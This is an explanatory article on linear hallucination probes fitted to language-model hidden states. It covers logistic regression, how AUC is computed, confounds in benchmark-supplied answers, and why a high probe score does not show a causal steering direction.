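# Hallucination probes on last-token hidden states: what logistic regression finds and whether a high AUC shows a causal direction

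## What a hallucination probe is and how it is scored

A hallucination probe is a small classifier that takes a vector from inside a language model and predicts whether an answer is false or unsupported. Researchers run text through the model without changing it, save the vector from one chosen point, and fit the classifier, usually logistic regression, to a few hundred or several thousand labeled vectors. Probes are appealing mainly because they take little compute. They need one run of the model, while many other methods generate several extra answers and compare them, or check claims against an outside source. Probes have also scored well enough that some researchers see them as evidence of a "hallucination direction", something inside the model that one could alter to reduce its errors. Judging that idea requires attention to which vector the probe gets, what the labels mean and who wrote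 the answers.

### From a question to a vector

*Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?* (Duan, Yang and Tam, 2024) gives the example question "What happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds?" with two answers, "Nothing happens" and "You grow watermelons in your stomach."

A language model first splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one, its embedding. In LLaMA-2 7B, one of the models Duan and colleagues studied, every vector has 4,096 numbers. The vectors then pass through 32 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other token positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on one position at a time. Both parts add their output to the vector already there, so for a single token

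h(after layer ℓ) = h(after layer ℓ − 1) + attention output + feed-forward output.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it equals the embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. The hidden state is this sum for one token after a given layer. After the final layer, the model turns the last token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

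Probes usually take the last token because its hidden state is the only one that can summarise the whole text. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that in models of this type, attention at a given position can draw only on that position and earlier ones. The hidden state at "watermelon" therefore cannot depend on "seeds". The last token's hidden state may still be an incomplete summary, since the model is trained to predict tokens rather than to keep a record of what came before.

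"Last token" can mean the last token of the prompt, before any answer exists, or the last token of the answer, when the model has processed both question and answer. Duan and colleagues saved both kinds of state and pointed out that the end-of-prompt state is identical whichever answer follows, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. A probe on that state can at best predict that the model is likely to get the question wrong, while a probe at the end of the answer can respond to the particular answer.

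### Three things called hallucination

Papers use "hallucination" for a factual error, a claim that a given document does not support, or an invented answer about something that does not exist. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a hallucination benchmark, includes examples showing that an answer can be one of these without being another. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 answers that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo in 2021. By late 2024 that is a factual error, although it agrees with everything in the training data. Another model gets a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. Asked where they took place according to the document, it answers Paris, which is true but unsupported by the document. A model asked about a Hong Kong bookstore named Storyhouse praises its unique collection of novels, but no such bookstore exists.

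Bang and colleagues use "hallucination" only for output that is inconsistent with the training data or the input, so they would not apply it to the Tokyo answer. They separate hallucinations from other errors partly because the remedies differ. For example, a model that declines to answer when unsure hallucinates less without knowing any more. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses a broader definition, in which conflict with world knowledge is one of the two main types of hallucination. Probe studies tend to use the broader definition, since many of their labels come from question-answering benchmarks that mark answers right or wrong.

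The definition of hallucination matters because a probe learns whatever the labels mark. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, use one dataset in which a true statement counts as hallucinated if the supplied document does not support it, and another, about nonexistent entities, in which an answer counts as hallucinated if it does not reject the false premise. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) counts any specific guess as a hallucination, even one that happens to be correct. A probe that scores well on one of these labels may not score well on the others.

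### The classifier

Logistic regression turns a hidden state h into a probability of hallucination:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The vector w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The product w·h is the sum of each number in h times its weight. When w·h + b is 0, p is 0.5. A value of 2 gives about 0.88, and −2 gives about 0.12. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the probe has 4,097 fitted values. The direction of w in the space of hidden states is called the probe direction.

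Fitting means choosing w and b to make the following sum as small as possible over the training examples:

sum of −log(probability given to the correct label) + (1/2C) × (sum of squared weights).

The second term is the L2 penalty, which discourages large weights. A smaller C makes it stronger. By default, scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression* uses this penalty with C = 1. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) uses the same setting for its ordinary linear probes.

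Because the penalty treats all weights alike, the scale of the inputs matters. A coordinate of h that varies little needs a larger weight, and so incurs a larger penalty, to influence the result as much as one that varies widely. Many researchers therefore standardise each coordinate first, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the training examples only. The fitted probe can then be applied to raw hidden states by dividing each weight by the same standard deviation and adjusting b.

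Even with the penalty, a probe needs separate test data. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, capped each dataset at 400 items and split them 70:10:20 into training, validation and test sets. That leaves about 280 training examples against 3,584 or 4,096 weights. With more weights than examples, a linear classifier can almost always separate the training set perfectly, even if the labels are random. Only examples left out of the fit can therefore show whether the probe has found a regularity. Agnimo and colleagues also kept all responses to the same query on one side of the split, so that questions shared between training and test data could not inflate the detector's score.

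Researchers should also choose the layer without using the test set. A 32-layer model has 33 vectors for each token, counting the embedding, and researchers commonly fit a probe on each and report the best result. If they use test scores to pick the best probe, the reported score will be somewhat too high because the top score out of 33 is partly luck. Mrykhin and Malykh picked the layer on a validation set and then scored the probe on other data.

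### AUC by hand

The usual metric is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated example gets a higher probe score than a randomly chosen correct one. Suppose a probe gives three hallucinated answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three correct answers 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a hallucinated answer with a correct one. The hallucinated answers at 0.9 and 0.7 score higher than all three correct answers, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than two. The hallucinated answer therefore scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, which gives an AUC of about 0.89. A tie would count as half, guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Some papers score truthfulness instead of hallucination, which leaves the AUC unchanged as long as they flip both the labels and the scores.

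AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If we call every answer that scores above 0.5 a hallucination, the same probe gets four of the six right, or 67%. Adding 0.5 to every score leaves the AUC at 0.89 but lowers accuracy at that threshold to 50%, because every answer is now classified as a hallucination. A high AUC means that some threshold would work fairly well, but that threshold still has to be found.

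AUC also does not reflect how common hallucinations are. A detector with an AUC of about 0.93 might catch 80% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flag 10% of correct ones. If half of all answers are hallucinated, 89% of the answers it flags will be hallucinations, but if only 5% are hallucinated, that share falls to 30%.

Small test sets also make the AUC estimate noisier. Aiersilan's 20% test set has 80 items, about 40 of each kind, which gives about 1,600 pairs. Because these pairs reuse the same 80 items, the estimate is much less precise than one from 1,600 independent pairs would be.

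### Who writes the answer

In a supplied-answer test, the benchmark provides correct and false answers and the model only processes them. Aiersilan used this design with TruthfulQA, a benchmark whose wrong answers imitate plausible human errors. For each question, Aiersilan paired the standard correct answer with one randomly chosen wrong answer, ran question and answer through the model together, and kept the hidden state at the answer's last token. The two classes are almost exactly equal in size.

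In an own-answer test, the probed model writes the answer, which is then marked right or wrong, so the model's error rate determines the balance between the two classes. Mrykhin and Malykh had models from the Qwen3 family answer trivia questions and marked the answers by substring match against the reference. They probed the hidden state before the answer began and, separately, the state at the second-last token after the model had processed the answer.

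The own-answer test is closer to how a deployed detector would be used, and it is probably harder. A benchmark's false answer may be one the model would almost never produce. The model gave reasonable probability to the wrong answers it wrote itself, so this test leaves out many of the obvious errors.

The end-of-prompt state depends only on the prompt, but it can help predict hallucinations in an own-answer test because some questions lead the model into error more often than others. In a supplied-answer test with complete pairs, any probe on this state has an AUC of exactly 0.5. Each question contributes the same hidden state twice, once labelled correct and once labelled hallucinated, so the two classes have the same set of scores.

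It makes no difference whether researchers save the states while the model is writing or afterwards. Agnimo and colleagues took answers that three models had already written and ran them back through the same models to recover the token probabilities, which is called teacher forcing. Some papers also use "teacher-forced" for the supplied-answer test, so readers have to check who wrote the text.

### Decodable information and information the model uses

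Linear probes began in image recognition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a classifier of the form softmax(Wh + b) at many layers of image classifiers. With two categories, this reduces to the logistic formula above. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many locations, and made sure that measuring did not alter the network. In ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer they listed.

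Alain and Bengio asked whether information about some factor is "present" at each layer. Information is decodable, in this sense, when a probe can predict it from the hidden state. The model may not use that information, in which case changing it would not change the output. In one of their experiments, they placed probes in a small network for recognising handwritten digits before training, when all its weights were still random. Probes on those random features had a test error of 2%, against 8% for a probe on the raw image. The digit's identity was therefore highly decodable, even though the untrained network could not name digits.

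Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, applied the idea to false statements. Their detector, SAPLMA, was a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, whereas many later papers use logistic regression. Its input was the hidden state at the final word of a statement, from one of five candidate layers. They assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics and made most of the false ones by swapping in a value from another row of a table, for example giving hydrogen the atomic number 34. They trained the detector on five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for the model OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA2-7b. The same classifier reached 54% on sentence vectors from BERT, an older and smaller text model, which makes it less likely that wording alone explains the result.

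Azaria and Mitchell also tested SAPLMA on 245 statements that OPT-6.7b had written and three people had fact-checked. The AUC was between 0.66 and 0.76, depending on the layer. Accuracy at the 0.5 threshold was only 56% to 64%, because SAPLMA classified about 70% of the statements as true when fewer than half were. Choosing a new threshold on 30% of the statements raised the best layer's accuracy to 71% on the rest. The best layer had also changed from the 20th to the 28th, and they had no good explanation for that.

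Azaria and Mitchell's classifier could tell true statements from false ones using the last token's hidden state, with accuracy well above chance on topics it had not trained on. The paper's title claims much more than these results support. The statements were labelled true or false, which does not test for lying. Azaria and Mitchell also never altered a hidden state to see whether the model would then generate different text, so their experiments could not show whether OPT or LLaMA2 uses this information when it generates an answer.

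## What the probe's weights point at, and what would make a direction causal

A fitted linear probe has several thousand weights, which together define a direction in the space of hidden states. For a simple statistical model of those states, a few lines of algebra show that the best weights depend on the noise as well as on the difference between correct and hallucinated answers. The probe's direction therefore may not point from correct answers towards hallucinated ones.

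### The best weights for two Gaussian classes

Suppose the hidden states of correct answers follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ₀, and those of hallucinated answers follow one with mean μ₁. Both classes have the same covariance matrix S, which records how much each coordinate varies within a class and how the coordinates vary together. The mean difference is d = μ₁ − μ₀. For a state h, the log-odds that it belongs to a hallucinated answer are

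log(p / (1 − p)) = −½ (h − μ₁)ᵀS⁻¹(h − μ₁) + ½ (h − μ₀)ᵀS⁻¹(h − μ₀) + constant.

The two terms that are quadratic in h are identical apart from their sign, so they cancel and leave

log(p / (1 − p)) = (S⁻¹d)·h + constant.

This is the logistic regression formula with w = S⁻¹d, a direction called Fisher's linear discriminant. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that under these assumptions no other score has a higher AUC, and that logistic regression finds the same direction given unlimited data.

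If the noise is spherical, with the same variance in every direction, S⁻¹ only rescales d, so the probe direction and the mean-difference direction are the same. Otherwise the two directions differ, unless d lies along a principal axis of the noise. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) describes the covariance of real hidden states, which have about 4,000 dimensions, as far from spherical.

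Real probes are also trained on limited data. With fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated S has no inverse, and the L2 penalty largely determines w. A very strong penalty keeps all the weights close to zero, so the predicted probability is nearly the same for every example, and the best-fitting w is then proportional to d. Sadeghi and Becker note that if the training classes are separable, w tends towards the maximum-margin direction as the penalty vanishes. This is the direction that leaves the widest gap between the two sets of training points. Two researchers who use the same hidden states but different values of C can therefore report different "hallucination directions".

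Standardising the coordinates changes the direction again. If a probe is fitted to standardised states under a strong penalty and its weights are converted back to raw coordinates, each weight is proportional to that coordinate's mean difference divided by its variance. This is the direction S⁻¹d would give if the correlations between coordinates were ignored.

The two directions can differ widely. Sadeghi and Becker computed a range of directions between the discriminant and the mean difference for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. Near the end that best detected these concepts, the directions had a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, or angles of roughly 63 to 76 degrees.

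### Weights that cancel noise

Brain researchers met this problem before language-model researchers did, because they also train linear classifiers on many correlated measurements and want to know which ones matter. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) give a two-channel example in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. The first channel records the brain signal of interest plus interference from the heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the best weights are 1 and −1, and the second channel gets as large a weight as the first even though it contains none of the signal.

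Haufe and colleagues call such a weight vector a filter. It has to amplify the signal and suppress everything else, and a single weight could be there for either purpose. In another of their examples, the classes differ only in the first channel, yet the best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first.

The same thing happens in a hidden state with two coordinates. Let d = (1, 0), so that hallucinated answers average one unit higher on the first coordinate and do not differ on the second. Each coordinate has variance 1 within a class, and the correlation between them is 0.8. Inverting S gives

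w ∝ (1, −0.8).

The second coordinate gets a large negative weight even though its distribution is the same for correct and hallucinated answers. It helps because it is correlated with the noise in the first. When the second coordinate is one unit above average, the first is on average 0.8 units above its class mean for reasons unrelated to hallucination, and the probe subtracts that amount. This reduces the noise variance of the score from 1 to 0.36 and leaves the difference between the class means at 1.

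The AUC follows from the same quantities. Take one hallucinated and one correct answer at random and score both along a direction v. The difference between the two scores is Gaussian with mean v·d and variance 2vᵀSv, so

AUC = Φ( v·d / √(2vᵀSv) ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Along d this is Φ(1/√2), or about 0.76. Along w it is Φ(1/√0.72), or about 0.88. The angle between the two directions is about 39 degrees. Moving from d to w makes the probe a much better detector without adding any coordinate in which the class means differ.

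Haufe and colleagues also show how to convert a filter into what they call a pattern, which describes how strongly the extracted signal is present in each channel. For a single filter, the pattern is proportional to the covariance of the data, with both classes pooled together, multiplied by w. With classes of equal size, this covariance is S + ¼ddᵀ. Multiplying it by (1, −0.8) gives (0.61, 0), which removes the false weight on the second coordinate. Sadeghi and Becker show that the pattern of the ideal probe always points along d.

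The gap between filter and pattern persists with noisy data. Haufe and colleagues simulated 64 channels with one signal and one distractor. The classifier weights correlated with the signal's true pattern at 0.44 without regularisation and 0.76 with an L2 penalty, while the patterns computed from those weights correlated with it at 0.96 to 0.99. All the filters gave sizeable weights to a group of channels that contained no signal, and this happened again in repeated simulations. A large probe weight on a coordinate, even if it recurs on every run, is therefore weak evidence that the coordinate carries information about hallucination.

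The mean difference also has a weakness, because it contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of texts. If hallucinated answers are longer, or mention obscure people more often, d will partly reflect those differences. Haufe and colleagues make the same point about brain data, where a pattern also includes channels that reflect other processes correlated with the one under study. Computing d instead of w removes the noise-cancelling weights but not the confounds.

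### One AUC, several possible effects

The analysis so far leaves out how the model uses its hidden state h. Suppose for now that the later layers map h linearly to some measurable behaviour, such as the log-probability of a false answer minus that of a true one. The behaviour is then g·h plus a constant, where each entry of the vector g is how much the behaviour changes per unit change in the corresponding coordinate of h. Adding a step v to h changes the behaviour by g·v.

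In the two-coordinate example, g could be (1, 0), meaning the later layers use only the first coordinate, but it could equally be (0, 1). The table gives the AUC along three directions of length 1 and the effect of a unit step along each.

| Direction | AUC | Effect if g = (1, 0) | Effect if g = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, (1, 0) | 0.76 | 1 | 0 |
| Probe, (0.78, −0.62) | 0.88 | 0.78 | −0.62 |
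| Second coordinate, (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |

The AUC column is the same in both cases because the formula for the AUC does not include g. If g = (0, 1), a step along the mean difference has no effect on the behaviour, a step along the probe direction pushes it the wrong way, and the most effective of the three directions has an AUC of 0.5. A researcher could not distinguish these two models by improving the probe's score, whether with more data or a better layer, and would have to change the hidden state and measure the effect.

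The plausibility of the second model depends on who wrote the answers. In a supplied-answer test, the labels come from a benchmark, and the coordinates in which true and false texts differ may not influence the model's own answers. In an own-answer test, the labels record the model's own errors, so something that affects those errors might well show up in d. In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) distinguish studies in which a stimulus comes before the brain activity from studies in which the activity comes before a response, and set out what can be inferred from each.

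A supplied-answer test resembles the stimulus design. The model computes the hidden state from the supplied text, so the hidden state cannot cause the text. If the experimenter also assigns the stimulus at random, any feature whose average differs between conditions must be an effect of the stimulus. Benchmark answers meet this condition only partly, since a false answer can differ from a true one in wording as well as in truth. The rule applies to average differences, so it covers d but not classifier weights, which can be large for features that the stimulus did not affect, like the heartbeat channel.

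In an own-answer test, the end-of-prompt state exists before the model has written anything, so it resembles the response design. A coordinate that predicts errors could help cause them, or it could share a cause with them. For example, an unusual name in the question might leave a trace in one part of the state and lead to a wrong answer through another. Weichwald and colleagues conclude that a feature correlated with the response is only a potential cause. They also show that a classifier can miss real causes. If one feature affects the response only through a second, the first adds no information to a classifier that already has the second. A probe fitted to an early and a late layer together might therefore put no weight on the early one, even if the information originates there. The state at the end of an answer comes too late to have caused that answer, but it can affect what the model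 writes next.

EleutherAI, a research group, argues in a blog post that interventions along the mean difference are optimal in the worst case, which would be a reason to push along d rather than w. A researcher does not know g but may be willing to assume that the later layers' own readout predicts the label at least somewhat, with higher values for hallucinated answers. In the Gaussian example, that assumption means g·d is positive, so a step along d always raises the readout. A step along w can lower it, even though w is the far more accurate probe direction. This happens with g = (0.5, 1), where the readout predicts hallucination with an AUC of about 0.60. The argument fails if the assumption is false, as when g = (0, 1). The readout then does not predict the label at all, and d is useless for steering.

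### Why removing the mean difference defeats every linear probe

Some papers offer a different kind of evidence. They remove a direction from the saved hidden states, fit a new probe, and report that its AUC has fallen to chance. With u = d/|d|, the removal is

h′ = h − (h·u)u.

The class means used to differ by d. After the projection they differ by d − (d·u)u, which is zero.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that when the class means are equal, no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss. By Jensen's inequality, replacing each prediction with the average prediction for its class cannot increase the expected loss. A linear predictor's average output for a class equals its output at the class mean, so when the means are equal, both classes have the same average. The replacement is therefore a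 constant prediction, and the original predictor's expected loss is no lower than that constant's. Belrose and colleagues also prove the converse for the loss used in logistic regression, which is that if no linear predictor beats a constant, the class means must be equal.

A logistic probe fitted after the projection therefore has only zero weights. If the researcher computed d on the training examples, the probe also gives every test example the same score, so its test AUC is 0.5. The same would happen with any labels, such as whether an answer contains a comma. He, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of privacy audits in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, a study of medical-image data. When an audit checks whether a probe has dropped to chance on the data used for the erasure, they write, that outcome "holds by construction".

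Lee and colleagues estimated d within each training fold, found an AUC of 0.499 after removing it, and concluded that the direction is "necessary". The result shows that it is necessary for a linear probe. It cannot show whether the language model needs the direction, because the calculation uses stored vectors and never runs the model with the direction removed. Their separate experiment on the model's answers does bear on that question.

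The information can survive the projection even if the probe falls to chance. Suppose that after the projection the correct answers lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the hallucinated ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both class means are (0, 0), so a linear probe finds no direction that separates the classes, but the product of the two coordinates separates them perfectly. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) has a similar toy example, with two points per group that a curved boundary still separates after linear erasure. The later layers of a transformer are nonlinear and could in principle use the remaining information.

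Even when the two classes have equal means, some linear scores can still separate them better than chance. As He and colleagues note, equal means limit the expected loss, whereas AUC measures ranking. If three correct answers all score 0 and three hallucinated ones score −1, −1 and 2, the means are equal, but treating lower scores as more likely to be hallucinations gives an AUC of two thirds. A fitted logistic probe would not find that score, because it minimises the loss.

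The theorem is more useful for choosing which direction to remove. Belrose and colleagues show that a linear projection equalises the means only if it sends d to zero, which removing the probe direction w generally does not do. In the two-coordinate example, removing w still lets a new probe reach an AUC of about 0.63, whereas removing d reduces it to 0.5.

Their own method, LEACE, gives the same guarantee with the smallest possible average change to the states. It moves each state along d by an amount that depends on the reading along w. In the example, with the overall mean taken as zero, the plain projection sets the first coordinate to 0, while LEACE sets it to 0.8 times the second. LEACE therefore keeps the noise that the two coordinates share and about halves the mean squared change, from 1.25 to 0.61. When researchers remove the direction inside a running model, a smaller change to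 the states makes it easier to attribute a change in behaviour to the direction itself.

### Sufficiency, necessity and specificity

Showing that a direction is causal requires changing the hidden state while the model runs and measuring the effect on its behaviour. A direction is sufficient if adding it to the hidden state changes the behaviour in question, and necessary if removing the state's component along it does. It is specific if random directions of matched strength do not have the same effect and the model's other abilities remain intact.

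*Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) uses nearly the same three terms for its interventions and stresses that they are operational. "Sufficient" means that the intervention, at the strength tested, had an effect on the prompts tested, not that the direction alone would produce a hallucination in every context.

In a linear model, the first two criteria would be the same test. Adding α units along u changes the behaviour by α(g·u), and removing the component along u changes it by −(h·u)(g·u). Adding the direction therefore has an effect exactly when g·u is nonzero, and so does removing it, unless the state has no component along u.

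A signal can be sufficient without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient, when the later layers are nonlinear. Suppose a model gives a confident false answer if either of two internal signals is strong. Strengthening one signal is then enough to produce the answer, but when both are strong, removing one changes nothing. If the model needs both signals, removing either stops the false answer, while strengthening only one may do nothing. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticises the common mistake of claiming necessity from evidence of sufficiency. Replacing some components may shift the model's output on average, but other pathways could shift it just as well. Necessity is a claim about what the model would have done on a particular input without those components.

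Specificity also needs care, because the usual control, a random direction, is easy to beat. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed g is typically about 1/64 in magnitude. A random step therefore has very little first-order effect, and almost any direction connected to the output will have a larger one, including a direction for answer length or formality. Beating random directions shows that the effect is more than a general disturbance, but not that the direction concerns hallucination.

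The simplest way to match two steps is to give them the same length. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports the effect of a learned direction (9.1 percentage points) next to those of a random one (−0.8) and an orthogonal one (−0.3). But steps of equal length can disrupt a model to very different degrees. Sadeghi and Becker instead compare directions at a fixed side effect, measured as the average change in next-token probabilities on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences. This prevents a direction from looking better merely because it disrupts the model more, though they acknowledge that equal disruption on neutral text need not mean equal disruption on the task.

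A model makes no false claims if strong steering makes it produce gibberish, or if it refuses every question. A measure that tracks only hallucinated answers would count both as successes, which is why the model's other abilities must also survive.

### Where the first-order account fails

For a real network, g is at best a local approximation. If B(h) is the behaviour as a function of the hidden state, then for a small step α along v,

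B(h + αv) ≈ B(h) + α ∇B(h)·v.

The gradient ∇B(h) takes the place of g, and it changes with h. Its component along the direction may be large for one prompt, almost zero for another, and opposite in sign for a third. Strong effects on individual prompts could therefore cancel out, leaving an average effect near zero.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, studied this dependence on context across four model families and 50 concepts. They treat a direction's causal influence as the product of how sensitive the output is to movement along it, how easily the current context allows the concept to be promoted, and how well the direction matches the model's representation of the concept in that context. Low sensitivity reduced the effect by 84%, and a context that made the concept hard to promote reduced it by 95%. A poor match could reverse the effect, so that pushing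 towards a concept suppressed it. Restricting a probe's training to a more influential part of the space improved steering by 17% to 118% while reducing detection by only 3%. Evidently many directions detect a concept about equally well, and fitting for detection alone does not pick out the ones that control it.

Large steps also shrink the rest of the hidden state, because transformers normally rescale the state to a standard size before each layer's computation. Adding a vector as long as the state and at right angles to it shrinks the original content to about 71% of its former size after rescaling. Doubling the added vector shrinks the original content to about 45%. Past some point the later layers receive mostly the added vector, in a combination that may never have occurred in training, so their response is weak evidence of how the model normally uses the direction.

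A first-order account can still be a good guide to small steps. Sadeghi and Becker tested a version in which only a step's component along d matters. It correctly predicted which part of their range of directions would steer best in all six combinations of model and concept, but it predicted the size of the effect less reliably. For truthfulness in Gemma, one of their three models, it predicted that the direction near the best probe would have 33% of the effect of the mean difference, but the measured figure was 64%.

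They measured truthfulness as the gap in log-likelihood between the true answer and the most likely false one. A model that always picks the likelier answer changes its choice only when that gap crosses zero, so an intervention can shift the gap on every question without changing any answer.

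## Probe AUC when the benchmark supplies the answer

Probes tend to score highest when a benchmark supplies both the correct and the false answers. Aiersilan (2026) and Lee et al. (2026) both used this design on versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. In both studies, a linear probe on a single layer had an AUC above 0.9 for every model and dataset.

### Twelve combinations of model and dataset

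Aiersilan used the chat versions of the models and rounded their weights to 4 bits so that the whole experiment could run on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory. The four datasets were TruthfulQA, HaluEval-QA, FEVER and one that Aiersilan built. HaluEval-QA gives a passage of evidence before each question, and ChatGPT wrote its false answers. FEVER consists of claims that people checked against Wikipedia. Aiersilan built the last dataset from short lists of facts, so that a true and a false item differ only in the key word, such as "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Berlin".

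TruthfulQA was the hardest dataset for the linear probes. They reached an AUC of 0.914 near the middle of Llama and 0.915 two-thirds of the way through Qwen, while Mistral's best score, 0.904, was the lowest of the twelve model-dataset pairs. On the other three datasets the probes peaked above 0.95, reaching 0.998 on HaluEval-QA and 1.000 on the synthetic facts. A neural-network probe with two hidden layers rarely beat the linear one by more than 0.01. That alone is weak evidence for a linear boundary, because a network trained on only about 280 examples has little chance of learning a curved one.

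Aiersilan compared the probes with detectors that need no training.

| Detector | What it measures | AUC over the 12 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Hidden state at the answer's last token | 0.904 to 1.000 |
| Attention entropy | How widely the last token spreads its attention | 0.489 to 0.941 |
| Embedding self-consistency | Similarity of 5 sampled answers | at most 0.541 |
| INSIDE EigenScore | Spread of the hidden states of 10 sampled answers | 0.433 to 0.529 |

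The two sampling methods at the bottom have the model write several answers to the prompt and measure how much those answers disagree. They never use the benchmark's answer, so their expected AUC is 0.5, as it is for a probe on the end-of-prompt state, however well they catch the model's own errors. Aiersilan acknowledges this mismatch and expects sampling methods to do better when the answers being judged are the model's own. The gap between 0.904 and 0.541 is therefore no reason to prefer a probe in a deployed system.

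Some of the methods that Lee and colleagues tested do process the supplied answer, so comparing them with the probe is fairer. Perplexity, which is high when the model gives the answer's tokens low probability, had an average AUC of 0.533. Asking the model whether the answer was true did better, with an average of 0.660 and a high of 0.812 on HaluEval. These were base models, which have had no chat training, so they may be bad at answering such a question. The difference that the probe picks up barely shows in the probabilities the same models give to the text, but perplexity also varies with wording and length, which could hide a real difference.

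Attention entropy did well only on HaluEval-QA, where its AUC was between 0.866 and 0.941 in the first layer. Aiersilan attributes this to the evidence passage, which gives the model a specific span to attend to when the answer has support. But attention entropy may mostly reflect the length of the text, because it tends to rise with the number of tokens and the first layer has done very little processing of meaning. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.973 on HaluEval's question-answering set from six surface features of the answer, without using a language model. That baseline makes a probe's 0.998 much less impressive, and TruthfulQA's 0.91 may be the more informative score.

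Aiersilan also checked the result without a classifier, by dividing the distance between the two class means by the average spread within a class. On TruthfulQA, this ratio peaked at the same layers as the probe for Llama and Qwen. But in six of the twelve combinations it peaked at the very start of the network, which Aiersilan attributes to token identity rather than truth. The check therefore supports the probe results in some cases but provides little evidence in others.

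### Best layers, and the data used to choose them

Lee and colleagues tested base models on TruthfulQA, HaluEval and FaithDial, a set of dialogues in which some replies are unfaithful to the source text. The table gives the best layers from both studies. Aiersilan's ranges cover the three non-synthetic datasets. The last three columns are from Lee and colleagues, with the AUC in brackets.

| Model | Layers | Aiersilan's best layers | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | FaithDial |
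|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 to 18 | 14 (0.937) | 12 (0.963) | 13 (0.951) |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 13 to 18 | 16 (0.940) | 14 (0.960) | 14 (0.955) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 19 to 25 | 18 (0.943) | 18 (0.961) | 18 (0.957) |

Probes on Llama and Mistral peak around the middle of the network, and probes on Qwen peak about two-thirds of the way through or later. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a similar pattern for models' own answers to financial questions, using hidden states averaged over the answer. The best layer was near half depth for Llama-3.1-8B and near two-thirds for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The difference between families therefore doesn't seem to depend on whether the model or the benchmark supplied the answer.

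Average AUC depends only modestly on the choice of layer. Lee and colleagues got 0.952 using the best layer in each condition, 0.941 using the middle layer every time, and 0.918 using the last. Averaging the predictions of five good layers gave 0.954, so the layers mostly carry the same information. On HaluEval, a probe a quarter of the way through the model already had an AUC of 0.941, so whatever separates the benchmark's answers is available early. Depth made more difference on TruthfulQA, where a probe at the same depth had an AUC of 0.855.

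Both studies report the layer with the highest AUC, which would inflate the score if they picked that layer on test data. An AUC near 0.91 on Aiersilan's 80 test items has a standard error of roughly 0.03. Picking the layer on the 40 validation items would avoid the bias but make the choice very noisy. Aiersilan estimates that using one fixed layer per model would lower the AUC by at most 0.02, so the choice of layer cannot account for most of the gap between 0.5 and 0.9. Lee and colleagues reran their analysis, making every choice inside the training folds, and the AUCs changed by at most 0.010.

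The same standard error applies to comparisons between the studies. Lee and colleagues' AUCs on TruthfulQA are about 0.03 higher than Aiersilan's, but that difference could be chance, so it isn't evidence that 4-bit rounding hurts the probe. Aiersilan did not test this directly by running the models at full precision.

### When the two answers to a question end up on opposite sides

In a supplied-answer test, each question contributes two items that share most of their text. A random split can put one in the training set and the other in the test set. Aiersilan shuffled the synthetic items individually. If the 70:10:20 split ignored questions, about 70% of test items whose paired item was also in the dataset would have it in the training set. Lee and colleagues used five folds stratified by label, which balances the classes but does not by itself keep pairs together. If items were assigned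 to those folds at random, the share would be about 80%.

One would expect this to inflate the AUC, and in other designs it does. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) considers a dataset with ten answers per question and a quarter of the answers held out for testing. All ten answers to a question land in the training set with probability 0.75¹⁰ and in the test set with probability 0.25¹⁰, so a question has about a 94% chance of appearing in both. If a model tends to get the same question right every time or wrong every time, a probe can score well on the test answers by recognising the question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that splitting rows at random had inflated its earlier results, and it switched to splitting by question.

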